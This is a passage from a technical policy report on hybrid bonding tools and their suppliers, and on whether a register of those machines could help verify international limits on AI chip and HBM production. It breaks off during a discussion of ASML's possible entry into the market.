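# Hybrid bonding tools as a future checkpoint for verifying limits on AI chip production

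## Why the machines that stack chips matter for verifying an AI agreement

Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon by fusing their copper contacts directly, without solder. Chipmakers already use it to stack some processors. The industry expects to use it in some later generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside nearly all AI processors. A few firms sell hybrid bonding machines, including Besi of the Netherlands, ASMPT of Singapore and EV Group of Austria.

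Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how many AI chips the world makes or how their owners may use them. No such agreement is in force, and one between rivals would depend on each side being able to check on the other. They would also need to check whether anybody is making AI chips in secret. If the best chips come to need hybrid bonding, and only a few firms make the machines that do it, a record of where those machines are might help with that check.

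### What an agreement would have to verify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one such treaty. It would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared site. Production would stop at any plant they could not monitor, and the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output, so that no state could stockpile chips and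 then withdraw.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually focus on chips because advanced AI requires them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists computing hardware among the most promising ways to verify what developers do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier must confirm both that computing power is used as its owners declare and that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres.

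Undeclared production undermines the second part of that job because most schemes for tracking chips start from a manufacturer's list. Modern processors carry an identity number burnt into the silicon at the factory. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya argues that the records of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's AI processors, could show which chips exist. That may well work for chips already made, but a declared factory's list would not include chips from an undeclared one. Customs records can also miss these chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture as a way to evade customs records, since a chip made and used in one country never crosses a border.

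A secret factory is also worse than a secret shipment of chips, because an AI chip is useful for a few years while a plant can keep producing for many. For this reason, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would normally allow chip sales between member states, but would require the governing council's consensus for a transfer of equipment for making AI chips.

### Three sub-problems, and the place of production among them

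Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer a useful way to see how production fits with the rest. They divide the enforcement of a hardware agreement into three sub-problems:

- *Preventing escape from the control regime*: no monitored facility breaks the rules with the chips it has declared.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition*: every newly made chip that could contribute to a violation ends up in a monitored facility.
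- *Detecting hidden capacity*: inspectors find the chips that already exist outside the regime and bring them in.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first on hidden capacity. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment on its roof or grounds, which satellites can usually detect. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for even after further work.

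Control over new chips matters so much because it determines how long the search for hidden ones must last. If every new chip enters a monitored facility, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, and any chips it misses will age. Otherwise, the search must continue for as long as new chips leak out.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that control over new chips is feasible today because so few firms supply the parts. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI processors use. Three companies make HBM. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If monitoring failed, governments could halt production, because there are only a handful of plants. They judge that a covert fab (a chip factory) cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because it would have to be too large and too complex. Scher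 and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise think that building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult.

Tracking chipmaking equipment becomes relevant when that judgement weakens. As AI methods improve, a dangerous system may need less computing power, so a smaller or cruder chip factory might be enough to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten say that tracking equipment as well as chips would then strengthen the controls on factories. They do not consider this urgent, and they expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the factory controls do. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That last omission is serious for any register of machines, because the state keeping the register may be cheating.

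No one knows how long such tracking would take to set up. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for materials and components, up to and including EUV machines, but they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks and have low confidence in their estimates.

### From wafer to accelerator

A fab builds the same circuit many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The wafer is then cut into dies, each with one copy of the circuit. Some dies do calculations (logic) and others hold data (memory), and the two kinds usually come from different factories.

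Processor speeds have grown much faster than the rate at which memory can supply data, so an AI processor can spend much of its time waiting. Chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce this wait. The manufacturer stacks dies of DRAM, a computer's working memory, on top of a logic die that handles traffic in and out. Fine vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through each die. In today's HBM, tiny bumps of solder called microbumps connect the wiring of one die to the next, and a machine joins the dies with heat and pressure in a process called thermocompression bonding.

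The finished stack then goes to a packaging plant. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic die and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. After testing, the resulting AI accelerator is ready to go into a server. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) notes that every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses HBM.

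Memory is stacked after wafer fabrication and before final packaging. Logic dies can be stacked too, since designers increasingly build processors from chiplets, which are dies designed to be combined in one package, and place some of them on top of one another. Hybrid bonding is already used in production for stacking logic, while its use in HBM is still a forecast. Bonding the polished surfaces directly, without bumps, makes the HBM stack thinner. It should also improve performance and save power, and AI Frontiers calls it likely to be critical for future generations.

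For a verifier, memory has some advantages over logic. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make 97% of HBM wafers, by AI Frontiers' count. But any agreement would have to include China, which also produces HBM. In early 2026 its leading DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was making second-generation HBM, which South Korean firms first produced in 2016, and was reportedly working on the third generation. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese producers would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. That estimate is very uncertain, and its units are inconsistent. It is based on 7 million dies, but at eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% yield, the arithmetic works only for 7 million finished stacks.

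HBM also has little use outside AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM and advanced packaging go almost exclusively into AI products, whereas Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. An inspector would therefore have little sorting to do on an HBM line, but at a logic fab would have to separate the AI wafers from all the others. Chipmakers would also find it hard to use less memory, which made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the four firms' AI chips by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues propose a large HBM capacity as one of the criteria for identifying an AI chip.

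With only three big makers, a verifier could put inspectors in their plants and count the stacks. Tracking the machines would help mainly where inspection fails, at an undeclared plant or at a declared one that makes more than its owner reports.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

Equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, as McGuire (2025) told the US Congress, and a verifier could not track all of it. The machines worth tracking are those used at a chokepoint, a production step that chipmakers need, that has few suppliers and that inspectors can monitor. Four tests determine whether hybrid bonding is a chokepoint.

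1. **The chips that matter need the step.** If a cheater can get a comparable chip by another route, a register of the machines will miss it. EUV lithography passes for the most advanced logic. Hybrid bonding does not pass for HBM today, because all three leading makers can stack their dies with solder. Even after a switch, a state might settle for older, soldered memory, so a good deal depends on how much worse the resulting accelerator would be.

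2. **Suppliers are few.** A verifier who wants to know where the machines went will ask the firms that sold them. With EUV there is one firm to ask. Each further supplier makes the record harder to complete, especially a supplier whose government has reasons to hide sales.

3. **Inspectors can tell the tool apart from tools for other uses.** A declared purpose is weak evidence of the actual one. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two neighbouring fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. One makes advanced logic and is under US sanctions. The other can import equipment because it runs only older processes. An automatic overhead track carries wafers between them, so for practical purposes they are one factory. Hybrid bonders raise a similar difficulty, since a machine bought for stacking logic might later stack memory.

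4. **Inspectors can count the tools and find them.** This includes the installed base, that is, all the machines already delivered and still usable when an agreement begins. A record that starts on the day of signature leaves those out.

The fourth test has a model in nuclear arms control, where states account for their nuclear material and inspectors look for anything left out. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketched an equivalent for chips, as a hypothetical and not a policy proposal. Equipment makers and fabs would both report their stocks of cutting-edge machines, and inspectors would search the fabs for undeclared ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, which makes a chip register easier to enforce than a register of a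 commodity made in many plants. That count covers chip fabs, so it does not show whether hybrid bonding tools are as few or as easy to find.

### Whether anyone has proposed watching hybrid bonders

At least one published proposal names hybrid bonding tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that an international body keep a register of the equipment and components that matter most for making frontier chips. The list has three tiers, with EUV machines in the first. The third tier, advanced packaging equipment, includes "wafer-to-wafer and die-to-wafer hybrid bonding machines", as well as equipment for making HBM and for CoWoS-type packaging. Suppliers would have to declare what they make, tamper-resistant records would track each transfer, and inspectors would visit both suppliers and fabs.

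However, the bonders get only one line. The discussion of the register does not say how many bonders exist or how much memory one could stack, and it does not address the fact that HBM makers still use solder. Other proposals do not name the machine. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM production and packaging, but they single out EUV lithography equipment, as does *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included export controls on any chipmaking equipment.

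AI Frontiers discusses hybrid bonding tools at more length, but as a gap in American export controls on China. An export control tries to keep a machine out of a country, while a verifier can accept the machine being there as long as its location and output are known. The case for hybrid bonders as a checkpoint therefore goes well beyond these proposals. It is an inference from the general argument for watching memory and packaging, and for HBM it also depends on a change in manufacturing that hasn't happened yet.

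## How a hybrid bond is made, die by die or wafer by wafer

Hybrid bonding works only if two surfaces are flat and clean enough to stick together when they touch. Most of the process is preparing those surfaces, and fabs do much of that work with tools they already own. Near the end, the hybrid bonder aligns the surfaces and brings them together.

### Preparing the surfaces

The process begins with wafers that already carry finished circuits and wiring. In the sequence given in *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface*, a deposition tool first coats each wafer with a dielectric, an insulating layer of silicon dioxide or silicon carbon nitride. The fab etches small holes in this layer, lines them with a metal barrier that stops copper from spreading into the insulator, and fills them with copper. Each copper plug is a pad that will later meet a matching pad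 on the other surface.

A machine then polishes away the surplus copper with a slurry of abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. Jonathan Abdilla of the toolmaker Besi, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Hybrid Bonding Better*, calls this the most critical step. Published limits on roughness differ. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* puts the permissible variation at about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Patel, Xie and Koch (2024), in *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow*, allow 0.5 nanometres for the insulator and 1 nanometre for the copper. Surfaces that are too rough touch only at their high points, and the weak bond may separate when the plant heats it.

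Polishing also deliberately leaves the copper about 5 nanometres or less below the insulator's surface. Copper expands more than the insulator during the later heating, so the pads swell until they meet. The pads never touch if the copper starts too low, but copper that starts too high pushes the two insulating surfaces apart as it swells.

A die may have several million pads, so even a tiny failure rate per pad can make many dies fail. *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025) models the yield of hybrid bonding, meaning the share of bonded dies that work. If a die has N essential pads and each forms a good copper joint with probability p, the die works with probability pᴺ. With a million essential pads and a one-in-a-million chance of failure for each, only about 37% of dies would work. In practice many pads are not essential, because power and ground pads have many duplicates and designers add dummy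 pads only to help the surface polish evenly.

Dust is the other main cause of lost yield. Patel, Xie and Koch write that a particle 1 micrometre (µm) tall leaves an unbonded area, or void, 10 millimetres across. Chen and Gupta put the main void at only hundreds of micrometres, but when two whole wafers are joined, a particle also leaves a trail of smaller voids running towards the wafer's edge. With the values in their model, a 1 µm particle near the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer would leave a trail about 9 millimetres long, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even a void half a millimetre wide would cover around 5,000 pads if their centres were 6 µm apart. Solder bonding tolerates more dust because the bumps hold the two surfaces apart.

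For this reason, plants generally do hybrid bonding in cleanrooms of ISO class 3 or better, comparable to those in a chip fab. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC and Intel are moving to even cleaner rooms, of class 2 or class 1, and that most packaging contractors would have to build new cleanrooms to do hybrid bonding.

In the last, chemical stage of preparation, a nitrogen plasma makes the insulator sticky by forming groups of oxygen and hydrogen atoms on its surface. Too much plasma damages and roughens the surface, according to *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*. Plants also wash the surfaces with water and high-frequency sound, either before or after the plasma treatment, depending on the plant. They then have to work quickly, because moisture from the air weakens the bond and corrodes the copper.

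### Alignment, contact and heating

The bonder finds alignment marks on both surfaces and moves one surface until the marks line up. Semiconductor Engineering gives the required accuracy as 50 to 200 nanometres, depending on feature size. Alignment must be more accurate as the pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads, shrinks. Chen and Gupta cite a recommendation to keep the total error within half the diameter of the lower pad. In their examples, that pad is half as wide as the pitch, so the limit is a quarter of the pitch, or 250 nanometres at a pitch of 1 µm and 75 nanometres at 0.3 µm. With a larger error, less copper touches copper and the electrical resistance rises. Each pad also sits closer to the pad opposite its neighbour, and the thin insulation between them can break down. If the error is large enough, the pads miss each other completely.

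The two surfaces are brought together at room temperature, and at first only weak attraction between molecules holds the insulators together. The bond spreads outwards from wherever they first touch. If a die's centre touches first, the spreading bond pushes the air out ahead of it, but if the edges touch first, they trap air and leave voids. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* that bowing the die to make its centre touch first also stretches it, which moves its pads out of line. They also show that adding more dies to a stack affects how the edges separate. Both problems matter for tall stacks of thin HBM dies.

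The plant then heats, or anneals, the bonded surfaces. The copper expands across the gap and fuses, and the insulators form much stronger chemical bonds. Tom's Hardware gives a temperature of 200 to 300°C. Semiconductor Engineering gives about 350°C and quotes an engineer at the toolmaker Lam Research who calls 400°C typical. The difference matters because memory can't tolerate the higher temperatures. Copper with a special grain structure can fuse at about 200°C.

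Researchers are trying to lower the anneal temperature further. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel bonded wafers evenly with anneals at 175 and 200°C. Electrical yield was only about 60% in two of the three samples, though Intel considered this a lower bound because of limits in its test design. The French research institute CEA-Leti obtained a yield of more than 97% after an anneal at 100°C, without plasma treatment.

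Finally, the plant looks for voids with an acoustic microscope, which sends sound through the silicon and shows unbonded spots as white. The images become noisy and faint at fine pitch. X-ray scans can show the buried copper itself, but they become slow at that scale. When two whole wafers are joined, Patel and colleagues say that the plant can redo the bond if it finds a misalignment soon after contact.

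### How many connections fit

If the pads form a square grid, the number of connections per unit of area is

density = 1 / pitch²

with the pitch in millimetres for a result per square millimetre. The older solder microbumps, at a pitch of 40 µm, give 1 / 0.04² = 625 connections per mm². A pitch of 10 µm gives 10,000, and 6 µm gives about 27,800. Halving the pitch therefore quadruples the number of connections.

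TSMC's finest pitch for stacked logic is 6 µm, although Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC's newest disclosed customer uses 9 µm. The same article reports a TSMC figure of around 14,000 signals per mm² for dies bonded face to face. That is about half what the formula gives for 6 µm, which would make sense if many of the pads carry power or are dummies.

The benefit for memory is less clear. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports a 10 µm pitch for HBM4 with solder, but the same publication's article on the bonding process says solder bumps currently allow 30 to 35 µm. If the 10 µm figure is right, solder gives memory makers the density they need for now, and the main attraction of hybrid bonding is the thinner stack, as the Lam engineer also says.

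### Joining wafers or joining dies

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a manufacturer joins two whole wafers and then cuts them into dies. In die-to-wafer bonding, it cuts up one wafer first, tests the dies and places the good ones on the other wafer. The chemistry is the same, but the choice affects which products are practical.

| | Wafer-to-wafer | Die-to-wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One alignment joins all the dies on both wafers | The bonder usually places dies one at a time |
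| Alignment error | Below 50 nm | About 100 to 200 nm in current tools, less in research |
| Die size | Must be the same on both wafers | Can differ |
| Testing before bonding | Cannot keep a bad die out of a stack | Can reject bad dies |
| Finest pitch shown at ECTC 2026 | 200 nm | 1 µm |

Experts disagree about how much more accurate wafer-to-wafer bonding is than die-to-wafer bonding. Patel and colleagues considered wafer-to-wafer far ahead in 2024, while Chen and Gupta cite results of about 50 nanometres for both methods. Woychik and colleagues, some of whom work for Besi, report that one of Besi's die-to-wafer machines has a specification of under 200 nanometres and did better than this in tests. They consider die-to-wafer bonding ready for high-volume manufacturing. That is true for some logic products, but the method may not be ready for a stack of 16 memory dies.

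In Chen and Gupta's model, dust causes more failures in wafer-to-wafer bonding because it leaves long trails of voids, while misalignment at fine pitch causes more failures in die-to-wafer bonding. The same small error in an alignment mark rotates a die through a larger angle than a whole wafer, and every die has its own error.

The finest pitches in the table come from the Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC), the main annual conference on chip packaging. In May 2026 imec (2026), a Belgian research centre, and EV Group showed wafer-to-wafer bonding at a pitch of 200 nanometres, with an alignment error below 40 nanometres on every die across a 300-millimetre wafer. CEA-Leti (2026) showed die-to-wafer bonding at 1 µm, in test structures with up to 100,000 links. Yields were as expected from 5 µm down to 2 µm, but at 1 µm the accuracy of existing bonders limited yields. The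 wafer-to-wafer pitch is five times finer, which by the density formula gives 25 times as many connections per unit area.

These are laboratory results on test chips, and production uses a much coarser pitch, but they suggest how reliable the joints can be. At the same conference, Applied Materials and EV Group reported 98% yield on chains of 20 million links at a pitch of 450 nanometres. If the links fail independently, that is about one failure per billion links.

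The two methods also overlap, which complicates any count of machines. In "collective" die-to-wafer bonding, the manufacturer attaches tested dies to a temporary carrier wafer, then bonds the whole carrier to the target wafer. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC uses a version of this for AMD processors with stacked cache memory, placing dies on carriers for both the top and bottom layers and then joining the two carriers with a wafer-to-wafer bond. So a wafer-to-wafer bonder can help make a product built from individually tested dies, and a register that covered only die-to-wafer bonders would miss that machine.

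### Why testing decides the method for tall stacks

Suppose 90% of the memory dies on a wafer are good. A manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot leave out the bad dies, and a stack of 16 dies works only if all 16 are good, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. If the manufacturer can test the dies and use only good ones, the remaining risk is in the bonding. A stack of 16 dies on a base die has 16 bonds, and if each succeeds 99.5% of the time, then 0.995¹⁶, or about 92%, of the stacks work.

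| Case | Good 16-high stacks |
|---|---|
| Untested dies, 90% good, perfect bonding | 19% |
| The same, with one spare die in each stack | 48% |
| The same, with two spare dies in each stack | 73% |
| Untested dies, 99% good, perfect bonding | 85% |
| Tested dies, 99.5% success per bond | 92% |
| Tested dies, 99% success per bond | 85% |
| Tested dies, 98% success per bond | 72% |

These figures are illustrative because memory makers do not publish their yields, but they help explain a disagreement about HBM. Woychik and colleagues name HBM as a product suited to wafer-to-wafer bonding, while Tom's Hardware says HBM stacks require die-to-wafer bonding. Either can be right, depending on the share of good dies. If 90% of dies are good, bonding whole wafers wastes most of the stacks, but at 99% it does about as well as bonding tested dies with a 1% failure rate per bond.

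A state making memory in secret may care less about waste than a company would. With 90% good dies and 99.5% success per bond, the wafer-to-wafer method would use about 94 dies for each working stack, compared with about 19 if dies are tested before bonding. A cheater with only wafer-to-wafer bonders could still make tall stacks, but it would need nearly five times as many memory wafers. That extra production might be easier for inspectors to notice than the bonders.

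Spare dies would reduce the penalty. In the table, a stack with two spares contains 18 dies and works if any 16 are good. The design must be able to switch off a faulty die and still pass signals through it. Each spare adds thickness, cost and another bond that can fail. Memory makers can also build spare rows and columns of memory cells into each die, so a die with a small defect still counts as good. This raises the 90% figure, and even a small rise greatly increases the share of 16-layer stacks that work.

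Spare pads protect the connections rather than the memory cells. Chen and Gupta found that sharing one spare among 20 pads did not help against dust, since a single void usually destroys the whole group. Giving each pad its own spare did help if the spare was far enough away, about 200 µm for die-to-wafer bonding and more than 400 µm for wafer-to-wafer bonding. Spare pads do little against misalignment, which tends to affect both a pad and its spare.

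The 92% figure also depends on two demanding assumptions. One is that the manufacturer can test dies without harming them. Test probes scratch the pads and shed particles, which solder tolerates but hybrid bonding does not. Pax Wang of the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that his company polishes the surface again after testing.

The other assumption is a bond yield of 99.5%. Chen and Gupta use a baseline of 0.1 harmful particles per square centimetre. At that density, about 10% of dies with an area of 1 cm² would have a particle, and if each particle ruined a bond, only about 20% of 16-high stacks would survive. A 99.5% yield would require about 0.005 particles per square centimetre, a twentieth of the baseline, even if particles were the only cause of failure.

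A mixed design could avoid some of these difficulties. Semiconductor Engineering reports that companies are exploring hybrid-bonding memory dies in pairs and then stacking the pairs with solder microbumps. If 90% of dies are good, 81% of untested pairs would be good, and the manufacturer could discard the bad pairs before stacking. Ignoring bonding losses, each stack would take about 20 dies, compared with 18 if the manufacturer tested every die first. Wafer-to-wafer bonding would then be nearly as economical as die-to-wafer bonding. No memory maker has committed to this design, but it is a good reason for a register to include both types of bonder.

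### Which steps need special machines

Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a brief by the analyst firm Futurum, divides the equipment into two groups. The first is Applied Materials' general tools for depositing insulators and metals, etching, plating, polishing and annealing. The second is an integrated bonding system that combines cleaning, plasma activation, drying, measurement and the bonder itself. Combining these steps is meant to control how long the prepared surfaces wait and to keep dust away, though a plant can also run them on separate machines.

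Tools in the general group would be poor choices for a register because fabs use them throughout chipmaking. An inspector would learn almost nothing from finding a polishing machine in a memory plant, even though polishing may be the hardest step to get right. HBM makers already need deposition, etching, plating and polishing to form the vertical wires through their dies, so a plant that makes soldered HBM has most of the types of tool that hybrid bonding needs. It mainly lacks the bonder, along with cleaner rooms and better control of the surfaces.

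The bonder is therefore the best machine to track, but its presence is easier to interpret at some plants than at others. Manufacturers have used wafer-to-wafer bonders in production for over a decade, first for camera sensors and now also for flash memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the vast majority of hybrid bonding in 2024 was wafer-to-wafer. A register of bonders would therefore include many machines that have nothing to do with AI. Die-to-wafer bonders have fewer uses, mainly stacking processors and cache memory, so an unexplained one would be more suspicious.

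Other changes at a packaging plant could also suggest hybrid bonding. Traditional packaging contractors have little experience with deposition, etching or polishing, and their cleanrooms are less strict. If one of them installed equipment for all three processes and upgraded its air filtration, an inspector would have reason to ask about hybrid bonding even without seeing a bonder. The same equipment would not stand out in a large chip fab.

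The process could become less demanding if a polymer replaced the hard insulator. Ahmad and colleagues describe experiments with polymers, which yield slightly under pressure and so tolerate more dust and roughness. Mitsui Chemicals and the packaging contractor ASE bonded copper and polymer this way at 200°C and a 10 µm pitch. If such methods reach production, more plants could do hybrid bonding without fab-grade cleanrooms, and inspectors would have to rely more on tracking the bonders.

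## Who makes hybrid bonders, and how concentrated the supply is

In late 2026, Besi is the only company with die-to-wafer hybrid bonders in volume production. Several companies have sold wafer-to-wafer bonders to makers of camera sensors and flash memory for years. A verifier asking for sales records would face both markets, and the die-to-wafer market will probably have more suppliers by the time HBM production needs those bonders.

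### Besi's lead in die-to-wafer bonding

Besi, which makes many kinds of machines for attaching and stacking chips, publishes a running total of its hybrid bonder orders. Customers ordered more than 100 systems between 2021 and September 2024 (Besi, *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q3-24 Results*, 2024). By the end of 2025, the total was more than 150 systems from 18 customers (Besi, *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results*, 2026). Besi's October 2026 release puts the figures at more than 215 systems and 23 customers, according to Sean's *What Does Besi Do?* (2026).

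Total orders therefore grew by about 50 in the fifteen months to December 2025 and by about 65 in the following nine months, so the monthly rate more than doubled. At the recent rate, the total would double again in about two and a half years. A register started now would have far fewer old machines to trace than one started in 2030.

Fewer machines are in factories than have been ordered. Besi warns investors that customers can postpone or cancel orders, generally without charge. EconoTimes' *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds* (2026) reports that some customers who ordered in the third quarter of 2026 asked for delivery to follow their production plans for the first half of 2027. To count the machines in factories, a verifier would need Besi's delivery records as well as its order book.

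Most of the business comes from logic chips. *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!* (Zhang, Wong et al., SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the business is concentrated at TSMC and Intel, and that die-to-wafer bonding runs in volume only in logic. AMD has shipped processors with hybrid-bonded cache memory since 2022. Besi reports that one unnamed leading logic customer has installed 30 of its bonders in six integrated production lines, an average of five per line. Those 30 bonders are close to a fifth of all the systems that customers had ordered by the end of 2025.

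Other uses are growing. Besi's hybrid bonding orders in the third quarter of 2026 came from logic, memory and co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the same package as a processor. Sean notes that a leading memory customer ordered both hybrid bonders and TC Next, Besi's thermocompression machine, for work on current and future HBM. A company that buys both is probably still comparing them, so these orders are weak evidence that HBM production is about to switch to hybrid bonding.

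A Besi bonder costs about 6 billion won, or $4.3 million, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026), which cites the Korean trade publication The Elec. At that price, all 215 systems would cost about $900 million, roughly as much as four or five EUV lithography machines. Ten bonders would cost about $43 million, which a government could easily hide in its budget, so cost would do little to stop a state from equipping a secret plant.

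According to the same report, Besi's machines cost about twice as much as competing ones. Samsung nevertheless made Besi its preferred supplier for a planned production line, although in July 2026 the two companies were still negotiating the price and changes Samsung wanted to the machine. Samsung's preference suggests that Besi's bonders still have a technical advantage, but the price gap gives every memory maker a reason to help a cheaper supplier catch up.

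Besi is also trying to stay ahead on accuracy. By the end of 2025 it had built a prototype that places dies to within 50 nanometres. The machine that Woychik and colleagues tested has a specification of under 200 nanometres. Greater accuracy matters most for logic, where the pitch is finer. Under the rule that Chen and Gupta cite, a 10 µm pitch allows an error of about 2.5 µm, more than ten times the error of current machines. If hybrid-bonded HBM keeps a pitch close to 10 µm, accuracy alone is unlikely to keep competitors out of the memory market. They will probably have more trouble with dust, yield and speed.

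### Kinex and the tie to Applied Materials

Besi has worked since 2020 with Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip equipment. Their joint product is Kinex, an integrated bonding system that Applied offers alongside its general fab tools. It combines Applied's expertise in treating surfaces with Besi's precise placement.

According to Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System*, Kinex measures alignment inside the system, so the plant can correct errors during production. Its software also tracks individual dies. Applied plans to add annealing inside the machine and increase the bonding force.

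Integrated systems complicate counting slightly, because a register could list the 30 bonders at Besi's logic customer as 30 machines or as six production lines. A verifier would do better to count bonders, because their number limits output and a plant might rearrange a line or remove a bonder from it.

Applied has also become a large shareholder in Besi. It bought 9% of the company in April 2025 (Applied Materials, 2025), and on 26 October 2026 it signed an agreement to raise its stake to about 20%. Applied does not currently intend to go beyond that level or seek a seat on Besi's board, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026). It will receive the new shares only after a US antitrust review, according to the Korean news report *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (권, 2026).

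The deal does not reduce the number of bonder suppliers, since Applied relies on Besi for the bonder in Kinex. A one-fifth stake without a board seat also falls well short of control. But the partnership could help a verifier, because two companies in two countries probably hold records of each Kinex system, and inspectors could compare them. For bonders that Besi sells on their own, there may be only one set of seller's records.

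### Other makers of die-to-wafer bonders

ASMPT is the best-established competitor, and sources differ on how close it is to Besi. The headline of Raaijmakers (2025), *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market*, places both companies in the lead, but Vishal Saroha, an analyst at the market research firm Yole Group interviewed for the article, calls Besi "the frontrunner in this segment". A year later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that Besi was the only supplier with tools in volume production and that the other suppliers were still trying to get a first tool qualified (approved by a customer for production).

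These accounts are compatible if ASMPT leads the challengers but no customer yet uses its bonders for volume production. ASMPT's statements fit that reading, since none of those cited here is an announcement of volume production. In mid-2025 it told investors that customers for its first- and second-generation bonders were at "different stages of setup, qualification and shipment". It expected to send a second-generation machine to an HBM customer in the third quarter, and it shipped second-generation machines in 2025. In May 2026 ASMPT (2026) was promoting a die-to-wafer bonder called LITHOBOLT for AI accelerators and HBM.

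South Korea has the largest group of challengers to Besi. In *Korea’s hybrid-bonding push targets Besi*, Raaijmakers (2026) counted four efforts there, each with different industrial partners, and described a growing determination to rely less on Besi. Korean memory makers are the obvious customers, and three local toolmakers already have close ties to them.

**SEMES** is Samsung's equipment subsidiary. According to TrendForce, Samsung asked it to supply bonders for the planned line for which Besi is the preferred supplier, and industry sources believed that its machine had passed Samsung's qualification. That seems to conflict with the SemiAnalysis article published three months later. Samsung may have approved a sample machine without yet putting any into production, or the industry sources may have been wrong. SEMES is also developing an integrated system for plasma treatment, cleaning,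 bonding and inspection, similar to Kinex. SEMES's head of research expects customers to start using hybrid bonding tools in earnest after HBM5.

**Hanwha Semitech** delivered its first hybrid bonder in 2022. It finished developing its second-generation model, the SHB2 Nano, in February 2026 and supplied one to SK Hynix for evaluation in April. Samsung is also reportedly considering Hanwha as a supplier.

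**Hanmi Semiconductor** is at an earlier stage with its new machine. 권 reports that the company plans to show a prototype of its second-generation bonder by the end of 2026. It also plans to open a factory in Incheon just for hybrid bonders in the first half of 2027. Hanmi is betting heavily that the market will grow, since it is building the factory before the new machine has won customers, but this does not show that the machine works well enough.

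Sales of bonders from SEMES to Samsung would be harder to verify because the two companies belong to the same group. When an independent toolmaker sells a bonder to a memory maker, inspectors can compare the seller's records with the buyer's, but SEMES's and Samsung's records would not be independent of each other. This is not evidence that either company would hide anything, but a good register should not depend on trusting one corporate group for both sets of records.

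### The evidence that ASML is building a bonder

ASML, the maker of EUV machines, may also enter the market. It has not announced a hybrid bonder. Zhang and colleagues base their case on three kinds of evidence:

- ASML filed 27 families of bonding patents between December 2022 and November 2024, mostly for die-to-wafer bonding. Later filings were not yet public.
- The Elec reported in March 2026 that ASML had begun designing the architecture of a hybrid bonder with two Dutch suppliers, Prodrive Technologies and VDL ETG.
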